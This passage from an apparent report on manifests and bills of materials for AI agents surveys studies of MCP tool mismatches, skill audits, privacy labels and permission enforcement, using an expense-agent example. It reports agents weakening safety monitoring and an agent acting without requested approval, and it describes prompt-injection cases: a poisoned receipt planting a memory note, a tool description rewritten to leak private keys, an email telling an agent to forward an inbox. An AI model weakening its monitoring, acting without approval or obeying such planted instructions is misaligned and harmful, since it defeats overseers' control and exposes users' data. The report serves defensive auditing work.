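Developers can sign a model in the same way, by hashing its weight files and signing the list of hashes. A buyer can then confirm who released the receipt reader, but not what data the developer used to train it.

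AIBoMGen addresses that gap by generating the record during training. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and results, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX file. A buyer can upload the CycloneDX file to check its signature and the linked record, or compare a dataset's hash with the recorded one. For the receipt reader, this would be much stronger evidence than a supplier's statement that it trained the model on "receipts-2025".

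In tests, producing the file took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The limits on what users can train are a bigger drawback than this delay. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and its developers must approve any new kind of training before they add it. They restrict training this way because a user who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record.

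A correct record can also describe a bad model. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would accept a correctly formatted dataset that an attacker had poisoned to corrupt the model's behaviour. It would then accurately record the poisoned file's hash. Buyers also have to trust the platform's operator, since the prototype signs everything with a single key. The record stops when training ends, so it doesn't cover the tools or permissions that a company later gives an agent built on the model.

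CycloneDX attestations are better suited to those later decisions because they can cover claims as well as files. They link the claims in a CycloneDX declaration to a specific requirement, such as "a person approves every payment". An attestation can also include scores for how fully the product meets the requirement and how confident the assessor is. If the assessor signs the attestation, a buyer knows whose judgement it contains but still has to decide whether the evidence supports that judgement.

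### Hardware attestation

Some projects use hardware to reduce how much a buyer must trust whoever operates the software. They often use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a measurement of the software inside it. An outsider can then compare that measurement with the expected one.

Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three such systems. Atlas uses Intel's protected environments to log steps in a model's training and later use. Laminator produces verifiable cards about a model's training and properties. AICert uses a security chip to tie a model's weights to its training settings and the hashes of its data. These systems need particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from Intel's protected environments. Most also use their own formats instead of CycloneDX or SPDX, so their records are harder to combine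 with a company's other manifests.

Hardware attestation could show that a running agent's harness was the approved version, and that its model was too if the company ran the model itself. That would help detect whether an attacker had secretly replaced the harness. It would reveal little about the expense system, which runs elsewhere and decides whether to accept a claim without approval. It also wouldn't show whether an instruction in the agent's memory came from an employee or an attacker.

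### When to issue a new version

A new manifest is worth issuing whenever a change could affect what the agent does or how anyone would find out. Software can detect most of these changes, though it may have to check several systems:

| Change | How software can detect it |
|---|---|
| Model | A new version name, or a new hash if the company has the weights |
| System prompt | A new hash |
| Tool | A new tool list or description from the server |
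| Permission | Different rights in the system that manages the agent's account |
| Memory settings | A different retention period, or new sources that can add notes |
| Approval or logging | Different settings in the harness or the expense system |

Permission changes are probably the easiest to miss, so the account system could trigger a new manifest whenever an administrator changes them. But a new manifest for every saved memory note would bury the important changes, so the notes belong in a log and only the memory settings belong in the manifest.

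To compare two versions of a manifest, a program matches their entries by identifier and reports what is new, missing or different. It should ignore details that change every time, such as the file's timestamp. A company can then set rules for handling the changes, such as letting a minor library update through automatically but holding back any release that removes an approval. Dutta and Moharir showed that a program can classify such changes correctly, but they tested it on edited files, not live agents.

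Inconsistent names can create false differences. In an example from Prado and colleagues, cdxgen and Trivy list a package as "react-dom", while Syft lists it as "@hot-loader/react-dom". If a company switched from Trivy to Syft between releases, the comparison would show one package removed and another added, although nothing had changed. Generating both files with the same version of the same program is safer. AgentBOM's developers designed it to produce identical output from identical code, which also makes real changes easier to spot.

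Hashes have a different drawback, which is that they show that a text changed but not how. Correcting a spelling mistake in the expense agent's system prompt changes the hash as completely as deleting the rule about user confirmation. A reviewer needs both versions of the text to tell the difference, so the company should keep old prompts even if it never publishes them.

### Hosted models that change without a new name

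These comparisons fail if a provider replaces a hosted model without changing the model's name, because the two manifests are then identical. Dated versions and the certificates that Chu proposes help only if the provider keeps its word.

A customer can look for indirect evidence that a model has changed by running the same tests regularly. The company might give the model 200 old receipts every week and record the amounts and categories it returns. It would first need to measure how much the answers normally vary between runs. A sudden rise in errors would then be a reason to question the provider, though an edited prompt or a fault in the harness could have the same effect. Steady results wouldn't rule out a change, because a new version might read receipts equally well but be easier to trick with hidden instructions.

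The manifest can at least record the date and results of the last test. An auditor would then know when somebody last checked the model's behaviour, which the name alone doesn't show.

### Bills of materials that monitor dependencies

Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, propose a bill of materials that updates itself while software runs. One monitoring program records the environment before a job starts, a second watches for software that loads during the job, and a third assesses whether known flaws matter in that setting. The researchers call these programs agents, although the programs follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Two are called MCP and A2A but are different from the protocols with those names.

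The system takes three snapshots of the software, one at the start, one after the packages are installed, and one just before the job writes its results. It merges them so the final file includes packages that a single scan at the start would have missed. If more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash, a person has to investigate.

Radanliev and colleagues tested the system on statistical jobs, such as anonymising data and fitting a regression model. They repeated each job and measured how closely its results, software environment and assessment of known flaws matched the original. The system scored 98.6%, compared with 87.4% for ReproZip, an established tool for repeating computations. The system used about 4% of the processor's capacity and less than 300 MB of memory.

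The comparison favors the new system because ReproZip wasn't designed to assess flaws, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore also report separately that the repeated output was byte-for-byte identical in 96.4% of cases with their system and 72.1% with ReproZip, so the new system's advantage doesn't come only from the scoring.

For a manifest, it matters more how much of the software loaded during a job ends up in the file. The researchers define a measure of this, the capture rate, but don't report it in their results tables. They do report that the rate of missed components rose by 14% when they removed the program that checks the environment beforehand, which suggests that the check is worthwhile.

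The tests didn't include any AI agents, and the method would need additions to work for them. A statistical job gains new abilities mainly by loading new software, which the monitor can detect. But the expense agent could gain the ability to approve claims if its server added a tool or an administrator changed its account, with no new software on the machine where it runs. To keep an agent's manifest up to date automatically, the monitor would also have to check the server's tool list and the account's permissions.

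## Differences between declared and actual behaviour

A manifest can be complete, signed and recent and still describe the agent inaccurately. A mismatch is any difference between what a manifest declares and what the system contains or does. Researchers have measured mismatches in MCP tools and installable skills, and for much longer in phone apps. The reported rates range from about one in nine tools to four in five skills, largely because the studies count different things.

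### Five causes of a mismatch

A better manifest would prevent some mismatches and do almost nothing about others, depending on the cause:

| Cause | Example in the expense agent | What a better file could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when written | The server's developer forgets to mention that "submit_expense" also copies each claim to a payroll firm | Prevent many errors, if it has a field for side effects and software fills it in from the code |
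| Component changed later | The server gains an "approve_expense" tool, but the manifest still has the old list | Prevent most errors, if software regenerates the file after each change |
| Description changed after approval | The security team approves the server, and its operator then rewrites a tool's description | Reveal the change, if it holds a hash of the approved text and someone compares the two |
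| Memory altered | An attacker's receipt leads the agent to save a note that one supplier's bills need no confirmation | List who can add notes, but not show which notes are false |
| Permitted tool used for an undeclared purpose | The agent uses pharmacy receipts to work out which employees are ill | State the permitted purposes, but not detect other uses |

An entry that was wrong when written can look exactly like one that went out of date. If a description lists a feature that the code lacks, the developer may have planned the feature and never built it, or may have built it and later removed it. An auditor needs the tool's earlier versions to tell which happened. The difference matters because regenerating the file more often would fix only the entries that went out of date.

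Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, tried to separate carelessness from malice in 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry. They compared the capabilities declared in each skill's metadata with those found in its code and instructions, using a common set of 29 capabilities such as reading credentials or sending data over the network. The two differed for 80.0% of skills. A classifier that combined fixed rules with a language model then sorted 163,754 of the differences by likely cause, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent.

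That split is only a rough guide, because a program can't determine a developer's intentions from the code. A careless developer and a thief could both fail to mention that a skill sends credentials to a website. Still, most of the differences were plausibly oversights. About 46% of all the differences were capabilities that developers declared but never used, which would gain an attacker very little. Wu and colleagues suspect that developers copied these from templates. A manifest generated from the code would help developers avoid both accidental omissions and unused declarations.

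There is much less evidence about altered memory. Wu and colleagues exclude it from their method because a skill's files contain no trace of what an attacker later plants in the agent's memory. A manifest wouldn't show this either, so an auditor would have to read the memory store itself.

### How the description-code study defines a mismatch

The most detailed measurement of MCP tools dates from June, when Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared thousands of tool descriptions with the code behind them. They count a tool's name and input format as part of its description, since the model sees all three. A tool is inconsistent under their definition if either of these conditions holds:

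- The function in the description differs from the function in the code (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act).
- The code has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim, meaning that the actual effects are not a subset of the declared ones).

The condition for effects works in only one direction, so a description that warns of an effect the code never has would pass. A developer could satisfy this half of the definition by warning of everything, which would be safe but wouldn't help an auditor decide which tools to test. The condition for functions is stricter, because promising too much and disclosing too little both count as mismatches.

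Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven categories. The first four in this table concern functions and the other three concern effects. The examples are invented.

| Category | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Finds a claim" | Finds the claim and the employee's salary |
| Overclaimed function | "Finds claims and card payments" | Finds claims only |
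| Misclaimed function | "Finds a claim" | Deletes the claim |
| Ambiguous function | "Handles claims" | Finds a claim |
| Resource overconsumption | "Finds a claim" | Copies the whole claims database first |
| State mutation | "Finds a claim" | Finds the claim and marks it as reviewed |
| Data leakage | "Finds a claim" | Finds the claim and sends the search to an outside analytics firm |

### The detector and its accuracy

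Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these mismatches. For each tool, it collects the description, the main function in the code, and any helper functions up to three calls away. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, because these often reveal side effects that function names don't.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code. The researchers expected its answer to depend on how they phrased the question, so DCIChecker asks once whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only on the category, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

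The full procedure worked better overall than either question alone. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of its warnings were false. The full procedure found 97.46% of the mismatches, and 96.00% of its warnings were correct. It needed the third prompt for 38% of the tools.

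The 97.46% recall is too high an estimate for MCP tools in general. The sample of 400 contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passes far more tools than it flags. Five of the 200 passed tools (2.5%) had mismatches. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full dataset. Adding those to the tools it flagged and removing the false alarms gives roughly 2,200 mismatches, of which DCIChecker caught about 83%. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the study's published mismatch rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

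The researchers also built 280 artificial mismatches, 40 in each category. DCIChecker flagged at least 38 of the 40 in every category except ambiguous functions, where it flagged 26. This is understandable, since people would also disagree about when a description is too vague.

### One tool in ten, one server in three

The full dataset contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent with their descriptions. It could not compare 2,170 tools because they had no usable description. Among the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, 11.20% were inconsistent, which is the better figure for an auditor who has a tool's description. 775 servers (35.00%) had at least one inconsistent tool.

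Of the mismatches, 75.2% concerned functions and 24.8% were undeclared side effects. Overclaiming was the most common category, at 35.40%. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because many developers describe features they intend to build. An agent that picks a tool for a feature it lacks will probably just fail at its task. Undeclared side effects are less common but worse for an audit, because the task succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further. They are also harder to anticipate when a tool lacks safety annotations, as most of the tools in Afsar's random sample did.

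In several of the real cases, a manifest generated from the tool's description would have contained a false statement. One tool submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately, so the manifest would list an approval step that doesn't exist. Another tool is described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but it uploads the file to an outside service. A third should only repeat a message back to the user, but it adds a secret key from the server's settings to the reply.

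These rates are far below the 80.0% that Wu and colleagues found for skills, but the two studies used different tests. Wu and colleagues counted every capability that appeared in only one of the two lists, so a skill that read a settings file without declaring it would count as a mismatch. Shi and colleagues asked whether the description as a whole was faithful to the code. A manifest with a field for every capability would have to meet Wu and colleagues' stricter test, and the results for skills suggest that few declarations written by developers would pass it.

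### Why the errors cluster

The figures for tools and servers don't fit together if errors strike at random. The dataset has about 8.7 tools per server. If every server had that many, and each tool independently had a 9.93% chance of being inconsistent, the share of servers with at least one inconsistent tool would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0993)^8.7 ≈ 0.60

The study found 35%, so the same number of errors must be packed into fewer servers.

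Part of the gap comes from differences in server size. If half the servers had 2 tools and half had about 15, the average would stay the same, but the expected share would fall from 60% to about 49%, because most small servers would have no errors and the large ones would have several each. Real sizes vary even more. In Afsar's sample of JavaScript servers, the median was 8 tools, but one server in twenty had 46 or more and the largest had 300. If Python servers vary as much, size could explain much of the gap.

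Shi and colleagues report two further signs of clustering. Only 183 servers (8.27%) had three or more inconsistent tools, but they contained 60.30% of all mismatches. Large servers would be over-represented in this group even if errors were random. In servers with several mismatches, 66% of the mismatches belonged to the server's most common category. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that share can't be below 50% for a server with exactly two mismatches.

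False descriptions are still likely to cluster on the same server, since one developer usually writes all of a server's descriptions from the same templates. An auditor who finds one false description on the expense server should therefore check its other tools before moving to the next server.

### A stable description can still be wrong

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how often servers' entries in the official MCP registry change. The study covered 19,099 servers, using 120 snapshots of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. "Description" here means the registry's own summary of a server, of at most 100 characters, and not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

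Few developers rewrote these summaries. The summary had changed for 3.3% of servers within 30 days and for 6.9% within 89 days. Afsar, citing Bharti's study, gives a slightly higher figure of 8.6% for servers whose description was ever rewritten. Three quarters of servers had no changes anywhere in their entry, including version numbers and packages, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

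Like the clustering of errors, this concentration makes simple extrapolation misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If changes had fallen on servers at random, 73% of servers would have changed at least once after 89 days. Bharti measured about 19%, because the same busy servers kept changing.

Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change often works poorly for descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past rewrites would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers that later rewrote their summary. The share falls to about a tenth when new servers are included, because they change the most and have no history to rank them by. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers, recommends rechecking a summary whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals. In that scanner, 747 of 18,543 stored verdicts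 referred to text that the registry no longer published. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry.

The low rate of rewriting doesn't mean that descriptions are accurate. If a tool's description had always said "Finds a claim" and its code had always deleted the claim, the description would be stable but false. If the developer then corrected it, the correction would count as drift. A developer could also make a true description false by changing only the code, and nothing in the registry would change. An auditor can use Bharti's study to decide how soon to reread a description, but can only find out whether the description is true by comparing it with the code or testing the tool.

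### Changes after approval

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of servers in the same registry. Its August 2026 census covered 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% of those 8,900 changed their description, packages or web addresses. In 40.6% of them, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

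These figures look much higher than Bharti's, mostly because Kraishan left out servers with only one version. The census found 3,242 servers with a rewritten description, which is 36% of the servers with several versions but 15% of the whole registry. Kraishan's records also go back eleven months, compared with three for Bharti's. Many of the silent changes were probably harmless, since correcting a spelling mistake in a description would count as one.

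Moving a server to a different host is more serious. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, had kept their registry name but changed the host in their web address. Most were surely routine moves, as Kraishan accepts, but an attacker who took over a server's entry could make the same change. Neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. If the expense agent's manifest listed the server only by name, it would still look correct after expense claims started going to another company's machine. Recording the host as well would at least let a program detect the change.

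Servers whose descriptions changed silently had almost three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. Such changes might be a useful early sign of a careless developer. But the comparison didn't adjust for the amount of code, and servers with more code tend to have more warnings. The comparison also doesn't show that changing a description makes a server less safe.

Changes to tool definitions can leave even less trace, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains the definitions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a security team that audits and approves a server. Weeks later, an attacker breaks into the server and rewrites the description of its file-reading tool, adding instructions that make the model leak private keys. MCP gives the client no built-in way to check that the tool is still the one the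 team approved. Checking the description against a saved hash of the approved version would reveal that the wording had changed, but would not detect a change made only to the code on a remote server.

### How many scanner alerts are real

An auditor can't rely on security scanner alerts alone to find false entries in a manifest. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of these alerts. They collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running, partly by using AI agents to repair broken ones. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Scanners also often disagreed about the same servers.

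When scanners flag nearly every server, their alerts are little help in choosing which ones to examine, even if some are true. A scanner built for the census also had low accuracy. Kraishan hand-checked 294 of its alerts and judged 56% correct.

The rate of correct alerts varied widely by type of problem. For software packages without a fixed version, 93% of alerts were correct, because the scanner only had to check one line of a file. For command injection, where an attacker gets the server to run commands of their choice, only 17% were correct. Detecting this flaw reliably requires following a piece of text through the program to see whether it reaches a command line, but the scanner only matched patterns. Correcting for false alarms reduced the estimated share of servers with this flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%. One person did all the checking and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so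 the true rates of correct alerts may be somewhat higher.

Language models don't automatically solve the problem. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent built on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers' code. A second agent using the same model removed the obvious mistakes and kept just over 15,000. The company then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438 (19%). The large difference suggests that a model is bad at catching its own false alarms, although the Haiku agent may have rejected some real flaws. People still had to review the 438.

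Scanners also miss most description errors, which they were not designed to find. Shi and colleagues ran two MCP scanners on 197 tools with confirmed mismatches. Agent Scan raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50 of them, and MCP-Shield raised an alert for 21. DCIChecker flagged 192, but those tools were in the test set because it had flagged them, so the comparison greatly favours it. As with cdxgen's rules, a clean result from any of these programs is only weak evidence that a tool behaves as declared.

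### What happened with phone apps

Phone makers began asking developers for structured declarations long before agent platforms did. A permission list states what an app may access, such as the camera or contacts, and the operating system enforces it. A privacy label tells users what data the app collects and why, but the developer fills it in, and nothing on the phone stops the app from collecting data that the label omits.

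Permission lists and privacy labels encourage opposite errors. If a developer leaves out a permission, part of the app stops working, while an unnecessary permission causes no trouble. Developers therefore tend to ask for too much, and early research on Android looked for apps with more permissions than their code used. Leaving something out of a privacy label doesn't affect how the app works, which encourages omissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that the permission field in an agent skill restricts nothing. In this respect, skill manifests are more like privacy labels, which have a poor record of accuracy, than permission lists.

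Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020 and told users that it had not verified developers' answers. For *Lalaine* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data each app sent with its label. They found errors in the labels of 3,423 apps (67%), and 3,281 of these apps sent data that their label didn't mention. The researchers had chosen apps that used sensitive data or whose label conflicted with their privacy policy, so the error rate for all apps was probably lower.

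*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites another study, of 1,759 iPhone apps, in which 80% of the apps that claimed to collect no data contained at least one tracking library. This is weaker evidence of inaccurate declarations than Xiao and colleagues' recordings, because an app can contain a library without using it.

Google's equivalent for Android is the data safety section. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined this section for 70 apps. For 37% of them, the developer claimed to share no data with third parties, but the app's privacy policy indicated otherwise. The developers of another 11% declared every type of data, or nearly every purpose for collecting it. Agent developers could likewise declare every permission in a manifest in case they need it later, and an auditor would then learn almost nothing from it.

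Later studies haven't found much improvement. *PrivPRISM* (2026) compared data safety sections with privacy policies and app code, and found that developers often failed to declare financial and location data. A manual check of the 50 games with the worst results found discrepancies in all of them, and their privacy policies listed an average of three more kinds of data than their data safety sections did.

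*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri et al., 2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, using custom hardware to operate each one for 20 minutes while recording its network traffic. Of these, 188 (58.0%) sent data without disclosing it properly. The true share may be higher, since 20 minutes is too short to trigger everything an app can do. The 58.0% and the earlier 67% come from different devices and differently chosen apps, so they don't show whether developers became more honest.

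This study is particularly relevant to agents because Apple has required a machine-readable privacy manifest with each app since May 2024. The manifest is meant for Apple's automated checks during app review, and an agent's manifest might be meant for similar checks by a buyer. Xiong and colleagues found that the manifests were often incomplete or misrepresented the data that the apps sent, even though the file was mandatory and its format was fixed.

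Dishonesty is only part of the explanation. Many developers build their apps with other companies' libraries and don't know what data those libraries collect. Xiao and colleagues found that 14 of 18 such companies' guides to filling in Apple's labels were incomplete, wrong or vague. The analytics library Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't list location data among the data to declare. Developers whose agents use outside MCP servers have the same problem. If the expense server's description omits the payroll firm, the company that writes the agent's manifest will probably omit it too.

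### Permitted access, undeclared purpose

Comparing an agent's declared capabilities with its actual ones could in principle reveal all the mismatches described so far. But an agent can also misuse capabilities that its manifest declares correctly. The expense agent needs to read receipts, so nobody would object to that entry in its manifest. If it also used pharmacy receipts to infer which employees were ill, it would be using the same tool, account and files.

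In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of misuse in 726 public skills, 563 of which handled personal data. Their program reads a skill's code and instructions without running them. It lists each point where the skill reads, infers, saves, sends or deletes personal data, and a language model judges whether that step suits the skill's stated purpose and the kind of data involved. This process flagged at least one step in 307 of the 563 skills (54.5%). The most common problem was data reaching a recipient that the purpose didn't justify. One skill offered to let users talk to their Apple Health data, but its instructions sent health questions to an outside company that the description didn't mention.

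Judging purpose is much harder than comparing lists of capabilities. Three people judged a sample of the same cases without seeing the program's answers, and the program agreed with them 83.2% of the time. But most steps are unobjectionable, so two judges who approved nearly everything would often agree by chance. A measure that corrects for this, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, came to only 0.35. The 54.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the problem is common, but a buyer shouldn't reject a particular skill based only on the program's judgement.

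The stated purpose is also a weak standard because the skill's own author writes it. An author who wrote "helps with all your health needs" could justify almost any use of health data. To limit this, Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues' program also requires certain data, such as health records and passwords, to stay on the user's device unless the skill asks for consent. Manifest designers could borrow both ideas by listing the permitted purposes and recipients for each kind of data. Software could check the recipients against network traffic, but it could not check the purposes the same way, because a receipt looks the same whether the agent reads it to file a claim or to learn about the employee's health.

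It is also hard to record in a manifest how an agent interprets its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A list of the agents' tools could not have shown that they would interpret the instructions this way.

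## Enforcing a manifest while the agent runs

A company can use a manifest to limit what an agent does, even though the manifest can't be used to predict how the agent will interpret its instructions. To enforce those limits, software has to compare each tool call with the declared permissions before the call goes through. These checks are ordinary access control, and they are dependable for facts that a program can look up, such as a tool's name, an amount or a web address, but much less so for the purpose of a call.

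### One tool call, from proposal to log

Suppose the expense agent's permission file lets it submit claims of up to £500 alone, requires a manager's approval for larger ones, and allows nothing else in the expense system. When the model proposes a call, a checking program reads the tool's name and inputs and looks for a matching rule:

| Proposed call | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "submit_expense", £212.40 | Claims up to £500 | The program forwards the call |
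| "submit_expense", £620 | Claims above £500 | The program holds the call and asks a manager |
| "approve_expense", £620 | None | The program refuses the call |

For the £620 claim, the manager needs to see the actual amount and payee, not the agent's summary of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that ties each approval to the exact inputs the reviewer saw. If the amount changed afterwards, the system would check the call again.

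The last call fails because no rule mentions it. Refusing by default is safer, but it also blocks legitimate calls that someone forgot to write a rule for. The program could ask a person instead, which would mean more interruptions.

The program then writes a log entry, such as this invented one for the larger claim:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z",
  "call": "submit_expense",
  "amount": 620.00,
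  "rule": "claims-over-500",
  "policy_version": "1.4",
  "decision": "approved",
  "approver": "m.patel"
}
```

An auditor can use the logged rule and permission file version to work out why the call went through, even if somebody has since changed the limit. Refusals belong in the log too, because twenty refused attempts to approve claims would suggest that something is misleading the agent or that the file doesn't suit the job.

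### Where to put the check

A company can check calls in four places, and each covers something different:

| Place | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Every tool that the program runs | Other programs that use the same account |
| A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers | Calls that pass through it, including their inputs | Tools built into the agent |
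| An operating-system sandbox | Files and network addresses | The difference between two requests to the same address |
| The agent's credentials | What the expense system accepts from this account | Whether the current task needs that access |

The best way to stop the agent from approving claims is to give it credentials for an account that has no right to approve them. The expense system will then refuse the request, whichever program makes it. But this works only if something checks the account's rights, and MCP leaves that check to each server's developer. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that some MCP servers make no authorisation checks, while many check once and reuse the result.

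Account rights are also often too coarse to limit amounts. The £500 limit needs a gateway that reads the inputs or, better, a rule inside the expense system. A manifest should record which system enforces each limit, so that an auditor knows which one to test.

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this to the tools an agent can see, the need for each call, the call's inputs, the data it returns, and the authority the agent passes to another agent. An expense agent with only one tool could still do a lot of damage if that tool accepted any amount and any bank account.

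### Permission files in coding agents

Coding agents already use detailed permission files. In its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic describes three lists of rules: allow, ask and deny. A project might have a file like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": [
      "Read(./secrets/**)",
      "mcp__expenses__approve_expense"
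    ]
  }
}
```

"Bash" refers to commands the agent runs on the command line. With this file, Claude Code can run the project's tests freely but must ask before sending code to a shared repository. It can't open the "secrets" folder with its file tools or call the expense server's approval tool. It checks the deny list first, then the ask list, then the allow list, and stops at the first match, so an allow rule can't override a deny rule. The Claude Code program enforces these rules, so instructions in the prompt can affect what the model attempts but can't change its permissions.

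However, an auditor can't learn all the agent's permissions from this file, because Claude Code combines rules from the user, the project and the company. Users can't override the company's managed rules. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a new allow rule in a local file, so the agent's permissions can grow through everyday use. The "/permissions" command lists every rule and the file it came from, which makes it a better source for a manifest than the project's file.

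The ask list can also be misleading. If a company turns on Claude Code's sandbox, most commands inside it run without a prompt by default, even if a rule requires a prompt for every command. More specific rules, such as the one for "git push", still apply. This design is reasonable because the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, but a manifest that copied the general rule would overstate how often a person reviews commands.

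Anthropic also warns that a command rule matches the text of a command and isn't a security boundary around the program it names. It recommends the sandbox for limiting file and network access regardless of how a command is worded.

Other products offer less control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most relied on frequent permission prompts, and the usual alternative was a language model that reviewed actions with little explanation. In OpenAI's Codex, users could turn this automatic review on or off only for all tools at once. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers selected "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking, and the recorded tool call was marked as not requiring approval. These products change quickly and the researchers couldn't inspect their internals,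 but the example shows why an auditor should test an approval setting before accepting it as evidence.

### AgentBound

MCP servers declare what inputs their tools accept but not what access they need to the computer they run on. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, add a manifest for this, modelled on Android's permissions. It uses a fixed vocabulary for access to files, the network, system settings, the camera and so on. For a locally run expense server, it might look roughly like this:

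```json
{
  "description": "Submits claims to the expense system",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ]
}
```

When the server starts, the user narrows these general capabilities to a particular folder and web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed-off environment that blocks access to everything else. The server's developer doesn't have to change any code.

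A language model reads each server's code and documentation and writes five drafts of its manifest, which a second model merges. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 never replied. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% therefore seems to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 final decisions, which is encouraging, but 21 is too few to rely on.

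Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries (96.4%). That percentage makes them look better than they are, because a typical server needs only a few of the 17 capabilities compared, and even an empty manifest would have agreed on roughly 80% of entries. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched completely. Most errors were missing capabilities, which in a system that blocks by default would break a feature rather than expose anything.

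In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound blocked the nine attacks that needed files or addresses outside the permitted ones, but it could not block misuse of permitted access. The container added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to server startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. The evaluation didn't measure how many ordinary tasks agents still completed, which is where capabilities missing from the manifest would have the most effect.

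### Progent

AgentBound's limits on a server stay the same whatever task the agent is doing. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rules written for each task, which cover the tools and their inputs. It blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first set of rules, which allows only a search for that email. After finding it, the agent needs to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules for reading email and sending Slack messages. These rules require approval because they give the agent more power. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts messages to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys,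 Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The agent can still post the summary.

To decide which updates need approval, Progent uses a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow any call that the old ones blocked, so the language model can't extend the agent's permissions by itself, even if it proposes a bad rule.

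The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user, so these results don't depend on good human judgement. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a company that wanted a person to review them would get few requests. With human review, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but this assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

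Progent probably adds more delay than AgentBound because it uses a language model to write and update the rules. Its main weakness is that those rules may be flawed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. If somebody typed an extra zero in the expense agent's £500 limit, Progent would enforce a limit of £5,000.

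### Over-broad defaults and how to narrow them

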